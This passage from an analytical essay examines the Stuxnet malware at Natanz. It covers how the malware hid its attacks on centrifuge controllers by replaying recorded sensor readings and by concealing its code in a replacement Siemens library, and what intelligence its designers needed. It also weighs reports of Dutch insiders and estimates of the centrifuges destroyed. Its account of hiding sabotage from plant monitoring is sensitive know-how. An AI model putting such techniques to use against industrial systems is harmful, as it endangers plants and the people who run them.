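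It is less clear why the attackers would have wanted a playback if the stored values froze anyway. The freeze may have ended too soon, because the plant's program began updating the stored speeds again as soon as it resumed, when the rotors might still have been returning to normal. A playback could have covered those minutes, but only if it outlasted the attack, and Falliere and colleagues describe it running only during the attack. The playback may also have been just a precaution.

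The playback also depended on Iran using WinCC. Langner could not find WinCC on any screen in the control room footage, though he says it might have run on panels in the cascade hall. If Iran monitored the drives with software that didn't use the Siemens library, only the freeze could have hidden the attack.

Popular accounts merged the two attacks early on. Schneier (2011), in *More Stuxnet News*, quotes a press report from that January that compares the recording to "a pre-recorded security tape in a bank heist" and combines it with centrifuges spinning out of control. But the 21-second recording belonged to the valve attack, which was disabled in the versions known at the time. A later retelling, *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet*, describes malware that made the centrifuges appear to be working perfectly to both operators and "digital failsafe systems". This is a fair description of the early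 version but wrong for the later one, which did not interfere with the system that isolated failing centrifuges.

### What engineers would have found in the PLC

An engineer who suspected the PLC would have connected a laptop and read its program. On an infected laptop, this request went through Stuxnet's replacement library. Falliere and colleagues describe how the library handled each kind of request:

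| What the engineer did | What the library did |
|---|---|
| Listed the blocks of code in the PLC | Left out Stuxnet's blocks |
| Opened a block that Stuxnet had altered | Returned a copy without the alterations |
| Requested one of Stuxnet's own blocks | Reported an error |
| Loaded a new main program | Added Stuxnet's code before writing it to the PLC |

Because of the behavior in the last row, the usual remedy of reloading a trusted copy of the main program would have infected the PLC again if the engineer used an infected laptop. Version 0.5 used the same technique, and the nine functions it intercepted included those for listing, reading, writing and deleting blocks.

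Stuxnet's code for hiding its changes to the PLC ran entirely on the Windows computer, so a clean laptop connected to the same PLC would have shown the extra code at the start of the main program. But the engineers at Natanz would have needed a reason to distrust their laptops, and comparing two of them would not have helped if both were infected.

An engineer could also have caught the later version without reading its code. Langner mentions using the diagnostic features of the engineering software or adding debugging code to the plant's program. For example, a counter that increased by one on every pass through the program would have stopped for the 50 minutes of the slowdown. But the engineer would first have had to suspect a problem with the drives, and the speed display showed no sign of one.

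### What Stuxnet could not hide

Sound was the most direct sign of the rotor-speed attack, but there is no public report that anyone in the hall noticed it. The valve attack did not tamper with the motors, so the hall would have sounded mostly normal until a rotor broke. Someone standing nearby might have heard the attack start, because it closed 330 fast-acting valves in each cascade.

The Institute for Science and International Security considers the vibration sensor on each centrifuge the plant's most important way to detect a crash. These sensors worked as usual during the rotor-speed attack, but during the valve attack their readings probably came from the recording, so a failing centrifuge would have stayed green on the screen. Its dot could have turned grey only after the attack, when the protection program received true readings again. Operators would then have seen several failures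 appear together, when the pressures were no longer being raised.

Stuxnet could not hide the broken centrifuges. Staff had to disconnect them, carry them out and install new ones in front of the IAEA's surveillance cameras. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reports that the cameras recorded workers removing "crate after crate of broken equipment" between late 2009 and the spring of 2010. But Langner thought in February 2011 that outsiders could not establish from the recordings whether the objects were damaged centrifuges.

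Enriched uranium output was a poor warning sign. If the valve attack stopped production in a cascade for two and a quarter hours every five weeks, the direct loss was less than 0.3 percent of the cascade's output. The rotor-speed attack interfered with the drives for an even smaller share of the time. Any larger loss had to come from centrifuges that broke or ran badly afterwards.

Such a loss may have happened under the early version. The Institute found that average output per centrifuge fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, while the number of centrifuges that Iran reported as enriching stayed about the same. One explanation is that some had crashed and Iran had not yet removed them from the count. In most of 2007, and again from late 2008, the plant used more than the expected ten units of feed for each unit of product, and the extra uranium may have gone into the dump tanks. But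 the plant had other problems, so the Institute thinks Stuxnet is unlikely to account for all of the several tonnes of enriched uranium that ended up in those tanks.

Albright and colleagues found that the production rate rose significantly during the rotor-speed attack, between November 2009 and February 2010, when Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges. They think the increase hid any losses. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) noted that totals covering several months might not show a short disruption. Iran's operators must have had more detailed figures, but these are not public.

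### Why bad parts seemed a good explanation

A broken centrifuge was weak evidence of sabotage at Natanz. Officials close to the IAEA put the IR-1's normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year, or about eight a month in a group of six cascades. A few more failures would hardly have stood out. Operators would have noticed a hundred in one afternoon, but a bad batch of parts could have caused those too.

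The broken rotors may not have revealed the cause. Langner thinks that alternating between excessive speed and repeated crossings of the critical speeds helped to disguise it. Engineers comparing broken rotors from successive months would have seen the effects of two different kinds of stress. By the time they examined anything, the attack was also over and the plant's own program was controlling the drives again.

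Outside experts had the same difficulty, even though Stuxnet could not falsify the inspection reports they used. Albright and colleagues already suspected Stuxnet in December 2010, but they also considered whether module A26, where most of the trouble occurred, had received badly made or assembled centrifuges. They found this possible but not very convincing, because it would be unusual for the plant's second module to be worse than its first, and poor manufacture did not explain why the centrifuges had taken so long to fail. In 2013, the Institute found that up to 20 percent of the centrifuges had crashed in the plant's first phase of operation. The Institute thought the valve attack might destroy a similar share of the centrifuges in a cascade, 18 percent, but wrote that "incompetent operations" could also explain the crashes.

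These experts had never relied on the screens at Natanz, so false readings cannot explain their uncertainty. By feeding false readings to the PLCs and screens, Stuxnet removed the evidence that would have pointed to the controls. The IR-1 also had a poor reputation, so the broken machines could be explained without sabotage.

Iran had reason to suspect sabotage. According to Albright and colleagues, a foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged Turkish frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant. An engineer who knew about this might have searched for tampered hardware. Replacing a suspect converter would not have removed Stuxnet, because its code was in the PLC.

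### How did the operators react?

Inspectors' records from the time are the best evidence of how the operators reacted. In June 2009, Iran was feeding gas into 12 of the 18 cascades in module A26. The number fell to ten in August and six in November, while the other cascades stayed under vacuum. Albright and colleagues infer that some kind of problem caused this. If so, the operators noticed a problem months before the large removal of centrifuges and responded by taking cascades out of production. The figures don't show what they thought the problem was. Meanwhile, Iran kept installing new centrifuges in module A28, which suggests that it did not yet think the whole plant was compromised.

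Iranian officials commented only after Stuxnet became public, and they contradicted each other. On 23 November 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the atomic energy organisation, said a virus had reached Iran's nuclear sites more than a year earlier but Iranian vigilance had stopped it from doing harm. Within a week, President Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Both men had reasons to play down the damage, and neither said when the staff at Natanz had found the cause. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team later told Langner that the team had run no tests of its own in 2010 and was following his published findings. This suggests that Iran's understanding of the code was limited even then, although other Iranian specialists may have been working on it.

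The more vivid stories came later and were secondhand. Sanger wrote in The New York Times in 2012 that the Iranians shut down whole cascades when a few centrifuges failed, and that they dismissed staff. He also repeated a story from IAEA circles that they had stopped trusting their instruments and posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Langner writes that the attacks drove Iranian engineers "crazy", but he inferred this from the design of the attacks and the plant's poor performance, and cites no engineer who said so.

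The shutdowns in Sanger's account fit the inspectors' figures for 2009, but no similar evidence supports the dismissals or the radio reports. Officials who took part in the operation also had an interest in describing the Iranians as bewildered. If the story about the radios is true, some people at Natanz had begun to doubt their screens, and the deception was less complete than the code alone suggests.

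## What did the designers have to know, and how could they have learned it?

Stuxnet's designers had to know how the IR-1 centrifuge behaves and how Iran had built a plant around it. Anyone with a few of the machines could study their behaviour, but details of the plant had to come from Natanz, its documents or its suppliers. The table lists parts of the code and the facts the designers needed to write them. The last column is inference, because the code doesn't show where its numbers came from.

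| Feature of the code | Fact it required | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for 1,064 and 1,410 Hz | The IR-1's normal speed and roughly where its rotor breaks | Centrifuge designs, or tests on similar machines |
| A slowdown to 2 Hz and back | The rotor runs above critical speeds that can damage it | General centrifuge engineering, or tests |
| A list of 15 stage sizes | The number of centrifuges in each stage | Design documents, plant drawings or an insider |
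| Rules for reading labels such as PV-A21-8-160 | How Iranian engineers numbered valves and sensors | A project file or wiring list from Natanz or a contractor |
| Identification numbers for two makes of converter | Which converters drove the rotors | Purchase records, suppliers or an insider |
| An expected pressure range and default readings | Normal pressures in the stages | Plant records or a test cascade |
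| Conditions of three and 35 days' running before the valve attack | How long a cascade takes to settle | Plant records, or experience with other cascades |
| Replayed readings and disabled warnings | What operators would see and how they would react | Pictures of the screens, an insider or general experience of control rooms |

### What the code proves

A number in the code shows only what the designers believed, unless someone else has independently confirmed it, in which case it is evidence of what they knew. Langner confirmed the stage sizes by reading them off Iranian control-room screens. The designers could not have worked out these sizes from Aqazadeh's 2006 television interview alone, because their list matches the real cascade and not the ideal one that scientists calculated from his remarks. They must therefore have had the actual layout by November 2007, when version 0.5 existed.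 The screens Langner read were not their source, because the footage is from 2008 and later. The layout may have come from an insider, or from a design document, since Langner writes that A. Q. Khan had supplied the arrangement of 164 centrifuges in four rows.

Outside sources also support the nominal speed. A senior official close to the IAEA put it at 1,065 Hz. In mid-2008, a year before the rotor-speed attack appeared, a government official gave Albright and colleagues the exact figure in the code, 1,064 Hz, so at least one government knew it in time. After the slowdown, however, the code returns the rotors to 1,064 Hz, while Iran often ran them at 1,007 Hz. The designers may have been working from the machine's specification rather than from observations of Natanz, or they may have expected the plant's own program to correct the speed afterwards.

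The labels are the best evidence of inside information. The letters at the start of each label loosely follow a published standard for instruments, according to McDonald and colleagues, but the rest of the format was specific to Natanz. The code accepts eight module names, A21 to A28. Iran had installed only module A24 before it began putting cascades into A26, and that work was under way by early 2008. The designers therefore can't have copied all eight names from working equipment. They had either seen a plan of the whole plant or extended the numbering themselves.

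The code is only suggestive evidence for the other rows of the table. Nobody outside Iran has confirmed the makes of converter. The designers might have learned about the controllers from Iran's purchases. Albright and colleagues write that Iran obtained Siemens controllers of this general type in 2002 or 2003, and that the IAEA established that Iran had probably diverted them to the nuclear programme.

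The designers also didn't have to know the pressures and valve addresses as exactly as one might assume from the code, because version 0.5 collected both at the plant. They only had to know how the plant was labelled and roughly how it ran.

It is even harder to tell what the designers knew about the operators. They must have thought that a 21-second recording could repeat for two hours without anyone noticing. That would be a safer assumption for someone who had seen the screens at Natanz, which showed pressures as numbers instead of graphs, but a control engineer might have risked it without seeing them. Langner jokes that whoever supplied the intelligence may also have known "the favorite pizza toppings of the local head of engineering". He is referring to the false calibration of the pressure sensors, which is itself an inference.

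### Did they need a working cascade?

Langner argues that the designers must have tested Stuxnet on a complete copy of an IR-1 cascade running on real UF6. He says that the code was too complex to work without thorough testing, and that both attacks affect empty centrifuges completely differently from those containing UF6.

This is a good argument for testing the valve attack with gas. A simple calculation gives the average rise in pressure, but it's much harder to predict how the gas would spread through stages that were mostly shut off, or what would happen to gas trapped in the isolated machines. The argument is weaker for the rotor-speed attack, because gas adds so little stress that even one empty centrifuge could show roughly the speed at which the rotor breaks.

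Testing with gas also doesn't require 164 centrifuges. The valve attack leaves only 54 of them open, and a test of a few stages might have been enough to check the calculations. The programmers could have tested much of their code on a Siemens controller with simulated signals and no centrifuges. Falliere and colleagues assumed somebody had set up systems that mirrored the target, but didn't claim that these included a working cascade.

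The code gives mixed evidence on whether the designers tested the attack on a faithful copy of the plant. If they had watched the pressure rise in one, they should have known how long it took. Yet the code sets both a pressure limit and a time limit for the wait. That could mean they didn't know, or that they were allowing for changes in how fast Iran fed in the gas. The later switch to attacking rotor speed is also a little surprising if the valve attack had worked in a full-scale test, unless the real plant differed from the copy.

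Reuters' *Israel tested worm linked to Iran atom woes* summarises a January 2011 New York Times report that Israel had tested Stuxnet over the previous two years at Dimona, its nuclear complex in the Negev desert. The newspaper's unnamed experts said that Israel had spun centrifuges there that were virtually identical to those at Natanz. These dates fit the rotor-speed attack but are too late for version 0.5. The American test that Zetter's 2026 article dates to early 2006 fits the valve attack better, though it is unclear which method the Americans tried.

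The United States had suitable machines. Libya had bought P-1s from Khan's network and surrendered them after giving up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and press accounts say the American tests used some of them. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* points out that neither government has acknowledged any part in the operation. If the reports are right, both countries could spin and break machines like the IR-1, which makes tests on rotors likely but doesn't establish that anyone filled an entire cascade with UF6.

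### Two accounts of the man inside

The designers could not have learned from centrifuge tests how Iran labelled its valves. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of how a human source reached the plant. The first appeared in September 2019, alongside an English-language article by Zetter and Modderkolk. The second, in January 2024, said the source was a different person.

| | 2019 account | 2024 account |
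|---|---|---|
| Who | An unnamed Iranian engineer | Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer |
| How he got in | Through a front company that installed equipment | Through his work for a transport company in Dubai |
| What he contributed | Data about the plant, then the malware | The malware |
| What carried it | A USB stick | A water pump |
| When | Around September 2007 | 2007 or 2008, depending on the summary |

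According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, set up two companies with Iranian employees and believable business records. The Iranians were suspicious of the first, and it never got into Natanz. The second got the engineer in several times as a technician. He collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans and Israelis used it to adapt the malware. That would explain how the designers knew the plant's labels. The date also fits, since someone submitted version 0.5 to the malware-scanning service about two months after the reported delivery.

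The same reporting describes sources outside the plant. Germany provided technical details of the Siemens control systems. The AIVD had broken into the email of Iran's defence establishment in 2000, which is how Western services learned about Natanz. Bob, in *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, adds that the Dutch could supply intelligence about the equipment Iran was buying in Europe. Such information might have identified the converters without anyone entering the cascade hall. Bob is less definite about the delivery, saying that the engineer either plugged in the USB stick himself or got someone else at Natanz to do it.

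The 2024 account of the water pump is hard to accept as described. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump…* reports that the malware was supposed to spread through the network once the pump was connected, but Langner told the site that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Version 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files, which need a Windows computer, and a pump does not contain one. But if the pump came with a Siemens controller, it may also have come with a project file, and an engineer could have infected a laptop by opening it. The pump would then have been a pretext for bringing in the file. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, told de Volkskrant that he could not confirm the method because it was still classified.

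The summaries also give different dates. DutchNews.nl puts the sabotage in 2007 and van Sabben's death two years later. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* puts the sabotage in 2008 and his death two weeks later, and SecurityWeek also says two weeks. The Curaçao Chronicle mentions several trips to Iran, but none of the summaries describes a second delivery. It is also unclear whether he knew what he was carrying. One source told de Volkskrant, "The Americans used us," and the Curaçao Chronicle reports that the Dutch services knew they were helping to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme but not that their agent was bringing in Stuxnet.

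The best support for a Dutch role predates the discovery of Stuxnet, so the discovery can't have influenced it. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quotes a report in De Telegraaf, another Dutch newspaper, that the AIVD had spent recent years on a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and that it had recently recalled an agent because it expected an American attack. The quoted passage mentions neither Natanz nor software, so it supports the infiltration more than the delivery of the malware.

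The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. In 2019 it told parliament it could not comment on "alleged involvement", and Interior Minister De Jonge gave the same answer in January 2024, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024), an appendix to the record of the Dutch lower house. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, says the AIVD's active participation "cannot be stated with certainty".

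Some of the information could also have come from spyware. *W32.Duqu*, by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, describes a spying program discovered in 2011 that was nearly identical to Stuxnet. They concluded that its makers either were the same people or had access to Stuxnet's source code. Duqu was discovered too late to show how the designers learned about Natanz, but it shows that people with Stuxnet's code also wrote spyware. The later versions of Stuxnet also sent the names and basic configuration of infected computers to the attackers' servers. Langner suggests that this could have helped the attackers identify contractors, and even secret nuclear sites.

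### Does an attack like this need a state?

Langner agrees that Stuxnet needed a state, above all for intelligence, infiltration and testing, but he denies that a damaging attack on an ordinary plant would need one. Power stations and chemical works use standard control systems from a few suppliers, so an engineer who knows one plant already knows much about others. Attackers could also use a less reliable method against many sites at once, and they might not care about being noticed.

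Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), he attributes most of this to the valve attack, including the cost of building a test copy of a cascade. The estimate therefore depends partly on a copy that may not have existed, and Langner gives no breakdown of the costs.

The effort of hiding the attack probably can't be separated from the effort of causing damage, either. Even attackers who didn't mind discovery would have had the same reason to test whether closing the valves broke anything. The false readings both disguised the attack and kept the plant's protection program from stopping it. The valve attack needed them, though an attack that could do damage in seconds might not.

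Even if Langner's proportion is right, others might not be able to afford the rest. SecurityWeek reports that Hayden told one of de Volkskrant's sources that Stuxnet had cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop. Half of that would still be far more than most criminal groups could afford. But the figure is secondhand, and two prominent security researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted it. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, finds it hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone calculated it. Reports also differ on what the money paid for. The Curaçao Chronicle says the software cost over a billion dollars, while Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch engineer planted billion-dollar Stuxnet malware at Iran nuclear site* says the whole mission cost a billion.

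The programming was probably a small part of any such total. Falliere and colleagues estimated that a core team of five to ten people had worked for six months, or 2.5 to 5 person-years. At a generous $500,000 per person per year, that comes to at most $2.5 million. Their estimate leaves out management, quality control and test systems, and they made it before they knew about version 0.5, so the true figure is higher. Even at ten times $2.5 million, the programming would have cost far less than $1 billion.

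If most of the money was spent on learning about one secret plant and getting into it, attackers with an easier target could save much of it. This supports Langner's argument better than his estimate of the cost of disguise does. But attackers who know a standard control system may still not know which permitted commands will break the equipment at a particular site. That depends on the process, the condition of the machines and any separate protection, which vary even between plants with the same controllers. Attacking many sites also gives defenders more chances to discover the method, although Langner expects they would need well over a year to protect themselves.

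In 2013 Langner could not explain why America's adversaries had not already tried such an attack. The US government has attributed the best-known later attacks, on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 and on a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017, to Russian state organisations, so they don't show that groups without a state behind them can do it. Other groups may have the ability and not use it, since criminals can make more money by holding a plant's computers to ransom than by breaking its machines.

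## How many centrifuges did Stuxnet destroy?

Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. The usual answer is about 1,000, the number Albright and colleagues believe Iran removed and replaced in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran has never published how many of those machines were broken or what broke them. The estimate covers only the later version of Stuxnet, and no comparable count exists for the years when the early version was active.

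### What the inspectors counted

The IAEA published a report on Iran about every three months, and each one described Natanz on a single day. Inspectors recorded how many cascades Iran had installed, how many it was feeding with UF6, and how many were under vacuum, meaning empty of gas but usually spinning. The reports didn't include the number of broken centrifuges or the reasons for changes in these counts. The inspectors' task was to check that Iran wasn't diverting uranium, which didn't require knowing why a rotor had failed.

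The totals are also less precise than they look. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 installed centrifuges, which is exactly 53 cascades of 164. A cascade with 20 broken centrifuges would probably still have counted as 164, and a centrifuge that broke and was back in service before the next report would not have shown up in the totals as a loss.

Most of the trouble was in A26, the second module that Iran brought into use. The table gives the state of its 18 cascades:

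| Date | Fed with gas | Under vacuum | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11, with centrifuges disconnected |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Nearly every claim about Stuxnet's effect is based on the row for January 2010. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), the report for that date, states only that Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges" from the 11 cascades. Those cascades hold 1,804 centrifuges, so the true number could be anything up to that total, though some accounts treat all of them as lost.

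The agency kept the disconnected machines in its total of 8,610 installed centrifuges at the end of January. That total equals 52.5 cascades, enough to include all 18 cascades of A26. In a supplement written that February, months before Stuxnet became public, the Institute for Science and International Security left out the 11 disconnected cascades and counted 6,724 centrifuges, but neither total shows how many had broken.

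The table also suggests that the cascades Iran took apart were already out of production. In November, 12 cascades in A26 were under vacuum. By the end of January only one was, 11 had missing machines, and the number being fed was still six. Unless Iran had swapped some cascades around, the 11 were among the 12 that had been under vacuum in November. At most six of the 11 had stopped enriching since June, so at least five had probably been spinning empty the whole time.

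This is at best weak evidence for the rotor-speed attack. An empty rotor can still break, but Langner writes that changing the speed affects empty centrifuges completely differently. Mistakes in handling the gas are a poorer explanation, because they would not have damaged machines that held no gas. Badly made rotors, however, could break with or without gas.

### From 11 cascades to 1,000 centrifuges

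A figure of 1,000 centrifuges can't be calculated from the IAEA's snapshots alone. It equals about six cascades, or a little over a tenth of the plant. If the losses were spread evenly over the 11 affected cascades, Iran would have replaced about 91 of the 164 machines in each.

There is good evidence that Iran removed an unusual number of machines. Zetter (2011) explains that workers at Natanz had to line up every centrifuge they took out of service, so that inspectors could check that nobody was smuggling out radioactive material in it. In January 2010 they had been doing this for more than a month. The agency later reviewed its camera recordings of the removals. According to Warrick, hundreds of new machines then arrived to replace the old ones. But the recordings can't show which machines had broken and which Iran had removed as a precaution.

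Stuxnet's code is only weak evidence for the estimate. Six cascades hold 984 centrifuges, and the valve attack was written for groups of exactly six. But that attack was disabled in the version then spreading, and the inspectors found disconnected machines in 11 cascades, not six. The rotor-speed attack may also have synchronised six cascades at a time, but that would not explain the disconnected machines in the other five.

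At the end of 2010, Langner expected that Stuxnet had already damaged many more than 984 centrifuges and that the next inspection would clarify the matter. The inspection clarified very little. In February 2011 the IAEA reported 53 installed cascades, 31 of them being fed. There was no sign of another mass removal, but a steady stream of replacements wouldn't have shown up in these figures.

### How many would have broken anyway?

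At the IR-1's reported failure rate of up to 10 percent a year, a plant of 8,692 centrifuges would lose up to 869 a year, or about 217 a quarter. If Iran removed 1,000 in one quarter and all of them were broken, that rate would leave at least 783 failures unexplained.

That calculation assumes that every installed machine was at risk. In November 2009, though, the 17 finished cascades in the third module, A28, were neither enriching nor under vacuum, and a centrifuge that isn't spinning can't crash. Excluding them leaves 5,904 machines. The next table shows how the excess over normal losses depends on which machines are counted and on the failure rate:

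| Machines at risk | Number | Expected in a quarter at 10% a year | Excess | Expected in a quarter at 20% a year | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All installed | 8,692 | 217 | 783 | 435 | 565 |
| Spinning, with or without gas | 5,904 | 148 | 852 | 295 | 705 |
| Fed with gas | 3,936 | 98 | 902 | 197 | 803 |
| Module A26 only | 2,952 | 74 | 926 | 148 | 852 |

The second row is the most reasonable for the plant as a whole. For 1,000 of those 5,904 machines to break in a quarter without any special cause, they would have had to fail at a rate of 68 percent a year, which is higher than even Natanz's usual rate.

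The length of the period affects the result more than the choice of machines. The cameras recorded removals from late 2009 until the spring of 2010. If the 1,000 centrifuges broke over six months instead of three, the expected losses double. With all installed machines at risk and a failure rate of 20 percent, normal breakage would account for 869 of the 1,000, leaving an excess of only 131. These assumptions most favour the view that nothing unusual happened, but they are not very plausible, because they include nearly 2,800 machines that weren't running.

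Chance can't explain the excess either. If centrifuges broke independently of each other and the average was 217 failures a quarter, there would rarely be more than about 250 in any one quarter. The removals therefore probably had a common cause, but it need not have been Stuxnet. One crash can damage neighbouring centrifuges, and machines from the same batch share the same flaws.

### Bad parts, bad operators or a precaution

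The main alternative explanation is a batch of badly made or assembled centrifuges. Albright and colleagues doubted that Iran would have built its second module, A26, worse than its first, A24. But they also considered that A. Q. Khan's network might have secretly supplied the machines for A24, which would make A26 the first module built from Iranian parts. Iran and Pakistan acknowledged a transfer of only 500 centrifuges, however, and A24 held almost 3,000. The network would have had to supply up to 2,500 more, and there is no evidence that it did.

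The removals from A28 give some support to the idea of bad parts. At the end of January 2010, Iran had emptied one cascade there and was emptying another. The totals imply that it had removed between 82 and 246 machines, depending on how much of the last cascade it had installed. The IAEA's November 2009 report describes the A28 cascades only as installed, so these rotors had probably not been running and Stuxnet is unlikely to have broken them. Iran may have found a fault in the parts and recalled them, or it may have needed good machines quickly for A26 and taken them from A28. Either way, Iran was removing centrifuges that winter for reasons other than a crash, so the total removed overstates the number that broke.

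The Institute for Science and International Security suggested that poor operation might have caused the crashes in the plant's first phase, but that explanation fits the pattern in A26 less well. By late 2009 the operators had more than two years of experience, and if they were still careless, it is odd that A24 was damaged so much less.

Iran may also have withdrawn whole cascades as a precaution. If a third of the rotors in a cascade had broken for no obvious reason, a cautious engineer might replace the rest as well, whether the cause was sabotage, bad parts or both. In that case, too, fewer machines would have broken than were removed. The agency's word "disconnected" could cover working machines as well as broken ones.

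A24 is a problem for the Stuxnet explanation too. If Stuxnet broke a third or more of the centrifuges in one module, it should also have affected A24, unless A24 had different frequency converters or its controllers were never infected. Albright and colleagues also suggest that A24 may have been damaged and that Iran may have replaced its centrifuges fast enough to hide this. The quarterly figures would look the same in each case, so they can't be used to check this.

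The dates are consistent with Stuxnet, but the timing is tight for the first drop. The June 2009 build infected its first computer around June 23, and the attack could start no earlier than 13 days after the malware reached a controller. If Stuxnet caused the fall from 12 enriching cascades to ten by August, it had only a few weeks to get from a contractor's computer into the plant. The larger fall by November fits the timing more easily.

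Iran's own statements provide limited evidence. Salehi said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which means mid-2009, just before the decline in A26. President Ahmadinejad's admission that software had caused problems in some centrifuges is better evidence, because he had strong reasons not to make it. But he said the attackers had installed the software "in electronic parts", which could refer to equipment tampered with before Iran bought it, like the sabotaged converters reported at the pilot plant.

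Stuxnet is the most likely cause of a large part of the excess, given the timing, Ahmadinejad's admission and the match between the code and the IR-1. Bad parts remain a serious alternative, and both could have contributed, since flawed rotors are the first to break when their speed changes.

### Output rose while the machines were going out

Iran produced more enriched uranium during the months of the removals than before them. The IAEA verified a total of 839 kilograms of low-enriched UF6 by 17 November 2008 and 1,808 kilograms by 22 November 2009, so Iran made about 80 kilograms a month on average between those dates. Iran estimated that it made another 257 kilograms between then and 29 January 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Iran Report* puts the rate for that period at 117 kilograms a month and the rate for the following period at 120.

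The 257-kilogram figure was Iran's estimate. Using the plant's scales, inspectors could confirm only that 159 kilograms had gone into cylinders. They attributed the gap between what went in and what came out mainly to material still in the cold traps, which freeze UF6 out of the gas stream. The agency found this consistent with the plant's design, and the steady output afterwards suggests that Iran's estimate was about right.

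The plant's output rose by nearly half even as it was losing a thousand centrifuges. The cascades that Iran took apart were probably already out of production, so removing their machines did not reduce output at the time. The cascades it kept running used 9.8 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product, compared with an average of 11.5 the year before. Iran may have improved this average by stopping its worst cascades.

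The plant still lost some output. In the winter of 2009–10, each working cascade produced about 5 kilograms a month. If Iran had kept the other six cascades in A26 enriching at that rate for a year, it would have had an extra 360 kilograms, or about three months of the plant's output. That estimate is probably too high, because the six cascades it stopped are unlikely to have worked as well as the ones it kept.

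Several critics go further and argue that Stuxnet barely mattered. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and concludes that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. As quoted by Datamation, she adds that Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran", because Iran increased its nuclear-weapons potential while the world thought the programme had been set back. According to press summaries of her paper, Stuxnet also exposed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed.

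Barzashka is right about the evidence, but the idea that Stuxnet helped Iran overall is weaker. Output had already risen by January 2010, five months before anyone identified Stuxnet, so the rise can't be due to what Iran learned from Stuxnet's discovery. Iran could have improved the plant in response to the breakages without knowing their cause, but nobody has shown that it did.

Lindsay, a political scientist who wrote *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), takes a middle position. In a sentence quoted by the Cato Institute, he concludes that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The Cato article adds that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. A stockpile grows whenever a plant produces more than is used, so this growth shows that Stuxnet didn't stop Natanz. It is a poor measure of damage, though, because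 it doesn't show how fast the stockpile would have grown without Stuxnet.

### Two years or no delay at all?

Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years. In February 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security wrote, in a draft that Warrick quotes, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium". Both assessments can be true because they refer to different things.

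The number of enriching cascades showed no net growth for almost two years. Iran was feeding 30 cascades in June 2009, 24 that November, and 23 or 24 until August 2010. The number recovered to 29 in November 2010, according to the IAEA, and reached 31 only in February 2011. That 20-month gap is close to Langner's figure, although he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. Over that period Iran made more enriched uranium than ever, according to the Institute.

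A shortage of centrifuges can't have caused the standstill. In May 2010 Iran had 16 complete cascades in A28, or 2,624 machines, that it wasn't using. It wasn't short of gas either. By late 2009 it had converted 366 tonnes of uranium into UF6, while Natanz had used only about 21 tonnes of the gas since opening. Langner writes that Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in reserve, and argues that destroying all the running ones at once would have set Iran back no more than two years. He points out that Pakistan still built a bomb after an earthquake wrecked 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981.

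Langner suggests two reasons why Iran didn't start up the machines it had. The operators may have been reluctant to commission new cascades while the old ones kept failing for reasons they didn't understand. In that case, Stuxnet delayed Iran more by creating uncertainty than by breaking rotors. Or Iran may have been in no hurry, in which case Stuxnet didn't cause the standstill. The inspection reports don't show which explanation is correct.

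In mid-November 2010, Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. A month later, Albright and colleagues suggested that Iran might have been repairing damage or removing the malware from its computers. Iran gave no reason for the halt, and such a short pause can't have reduced its uranium output much.

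Analysts' confidence grew faster than the evidence. In December 2010, Albright and colleagues phrased their estimate as a question and called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation". By the end of 2011, Albright and Stricker wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Stuxnet had "likely destroyed" 1,000 centrifuges and that Iran had largely recovered.

### The early version

No centrifuge removal on a similar scale can be attributed to the valve attack. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear and infer from the later change of method that it didn't fully achieve its makers' goals.

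The best argument that Stuxnet had an effect is the Institute's comparison of the 20 percent of centrifuges that crashed in the plant's first phase with the 18 percent that one valve attack might destroy. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because 18 percent is the upper limit for a single attack. The code was meant to attack repeatedly, so several successful attacks should have destroyed more.

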